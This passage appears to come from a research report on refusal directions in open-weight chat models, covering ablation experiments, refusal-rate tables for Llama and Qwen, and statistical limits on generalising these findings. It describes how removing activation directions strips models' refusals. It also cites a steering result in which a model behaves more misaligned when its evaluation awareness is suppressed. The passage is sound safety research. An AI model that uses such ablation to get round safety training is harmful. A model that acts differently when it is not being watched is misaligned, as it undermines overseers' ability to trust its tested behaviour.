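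Suppose training moves every activation in the two-number model by (8, −6) and moves those on harmful prompts by a further (3, 4). The total change on a harmful prompt is then (11, −2), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with (3, 4). Subtracting the change on harmless prompts, (8, −6), leaves (3, 4). In the real models, the same subtraction raised the similarity to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen.

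Some of this improvement is built into the formula. Averaging it over the harmful prompts and rearranging the terms gives

average change = r(chat) − r(base)

where r is the difference in means in each model. The result contains the usual refusal direction, so it should resemble that direction unless the base model already has a large difference of its own. The lower figure for Qwen may therefore mean that its base model already separates the two sets of prompts strongly, perhaps by topic. A base model hardly refuses anything, so that part of the difference in means would not come from refusal training.

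Nakamura also removed the strongest directions of change and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts. To find these directions, Nakamura used the template control but did not subtract the harmless change. Removing one direction almost eliminated refusals in Gemma, but the other two models behaved quite differently.

| Directions removed | Llama-3.1-8B refusals | Qwen2.5-7B refusals |
|---|---|---|
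| None | 97% | 96% |
| 1 | 85% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% |

Removing the same number of random directions had much less effect. The directions came from ranking the changes by size, and the largest changes need not be the ones that control refusal. The results therefore don't establish that refusal has a single dominant direction, as Gemma alone would suggest, or that it is spread over many, as Llama alone would suggest. In Llama, removing only the direction ranked second had almost no effect. Siu and colleagues made the same model answer most harmful prompts by removing a single direction chosen for its effect on activations.

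Nakamura counted refusals with a phrase list and reported 100% agreement with a language-model judge on 150 of Llama's answers. But the paper describes seven answers that contained a refusal phrase and still gave harmful content, which the two methods should have labelled differently. Llama's refusal rates after the edits may therefore be slightly too high.

### From thirteen models to the next one

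Arditi and colleagues' method worked on all 13 models they tested. Even if they had drawn those models at random, the result would support only a true success rate above about 79% (0.05^(1/13)), with 95% confidence. Counting the five model families instead of the 13 models lowers that limit to about 55% (0.05^(1/5)). Researchers would need 59 independent successes and no failures to show in the same way that the method works on at least 95% of chat models.

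The 13 models were not chosen at random, and neither were those in the 16- and 24-model comparisons. Researchers often choose popular families because other researchers have used them, and they may be less likely to publish an experiment in which the method failed for no obvious reason. The limits of 79% and 55% assume random sampling, so they are probably too optimistic for real chat models.

In the four larger pairs of older and newer releases that Young tested, the newer model kept an average of 12.8 points more refusal after direction-based removal. The 95% interval for that average runs from −13.9 to +39.5, so even the sign is uncertain. A single new pair is harder to predict than the average, because individual pairs vary around it. If the pairs were a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution, a rough 95% range for the next one would be −47 to +73 points. The four pairs therefore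 provide almost no evidence about whether the next release will be harder to edit.

### What a single model can show

An experiment on one model can show that a mechanism exists in that model, and testing other models would not make that finding more certain.

One model can disprove a universal claim. Mistral Small is a counterexample to the claim that every newer release keeps more refusals after direction-based removal, and Gemma-4-31B is a counterexample to the claim that removing the difference in means works on every chat model within a fixed search. But Gemma-4-31B doesn't disprove the claim that every chat model has a working refusal direction, since the search may have missed one.

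Studying a single model can't show how common a mechanism is or what caused it. Comparing two releases doesn't identify the cause either, because developers change many things between releases. Labunets came closer to identifying a cause by varying only how a model's refusals began, but that result might not hold for a larger model.

Trott compared nine copies of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models. Copies of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and training order. Attention heads that focus on the preceding token appeared at about the same point in training in every copy, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied more. If this also applies to refusal, even two copies of the same model might have their refusal directions at different layers, and a researcher who reused the first copy's layer could wrongly conclude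 that the second had no working direction.

This uncertainty applies beyond refusal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a "somewhat open question" how far findings extend to other models, and notes that most of the research has covered just three model families. Refusal directions are unusually well tested, since researchers have looked for them in dozens of chat models, including some that are not transformers.

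### No published test on a frontier proprietary model

All the ablation experiments described so far used open-weight models. No developer appears to have published refusal rates for a frontier proprietary model before and after removing its refusal direction.

Developers study the activations of their own models. One of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its releases has a section on analyses of model internals, including large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues trained misuse detectors on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reading activations doesn't test whether removing a direction would stop refusals.

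Developers have also changed activations in proprietary models. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which subtracting a vector for awareness of being evaluated raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. This shows that steering can affect a large proprietary model, but the experiment concerned a behaviour other than refusal, and the post describes the result second-hand.

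The closest work on refusal itself studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model. Anthropic's researchers intervened on features related to harm and refusal, and the results were consistent with a direction that controls refusal. The researchers also suggested that the directions found in open models may represent harm in general instead of refusal. But the study examined individual features and did not repeat the standard ablation test on a large set of prompts.

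A developer already has the access needed to run that test on its strongest model. Publishing only the refusal rates would give outsiders little help in removing the model's safeguards, because they can't edit its weights. Until a developer publishes such results, any claim about refusal directions in the strongest models is an extrapolation from open ones, and the OLMo and Mistral pairs show how much the result can vary even among those.
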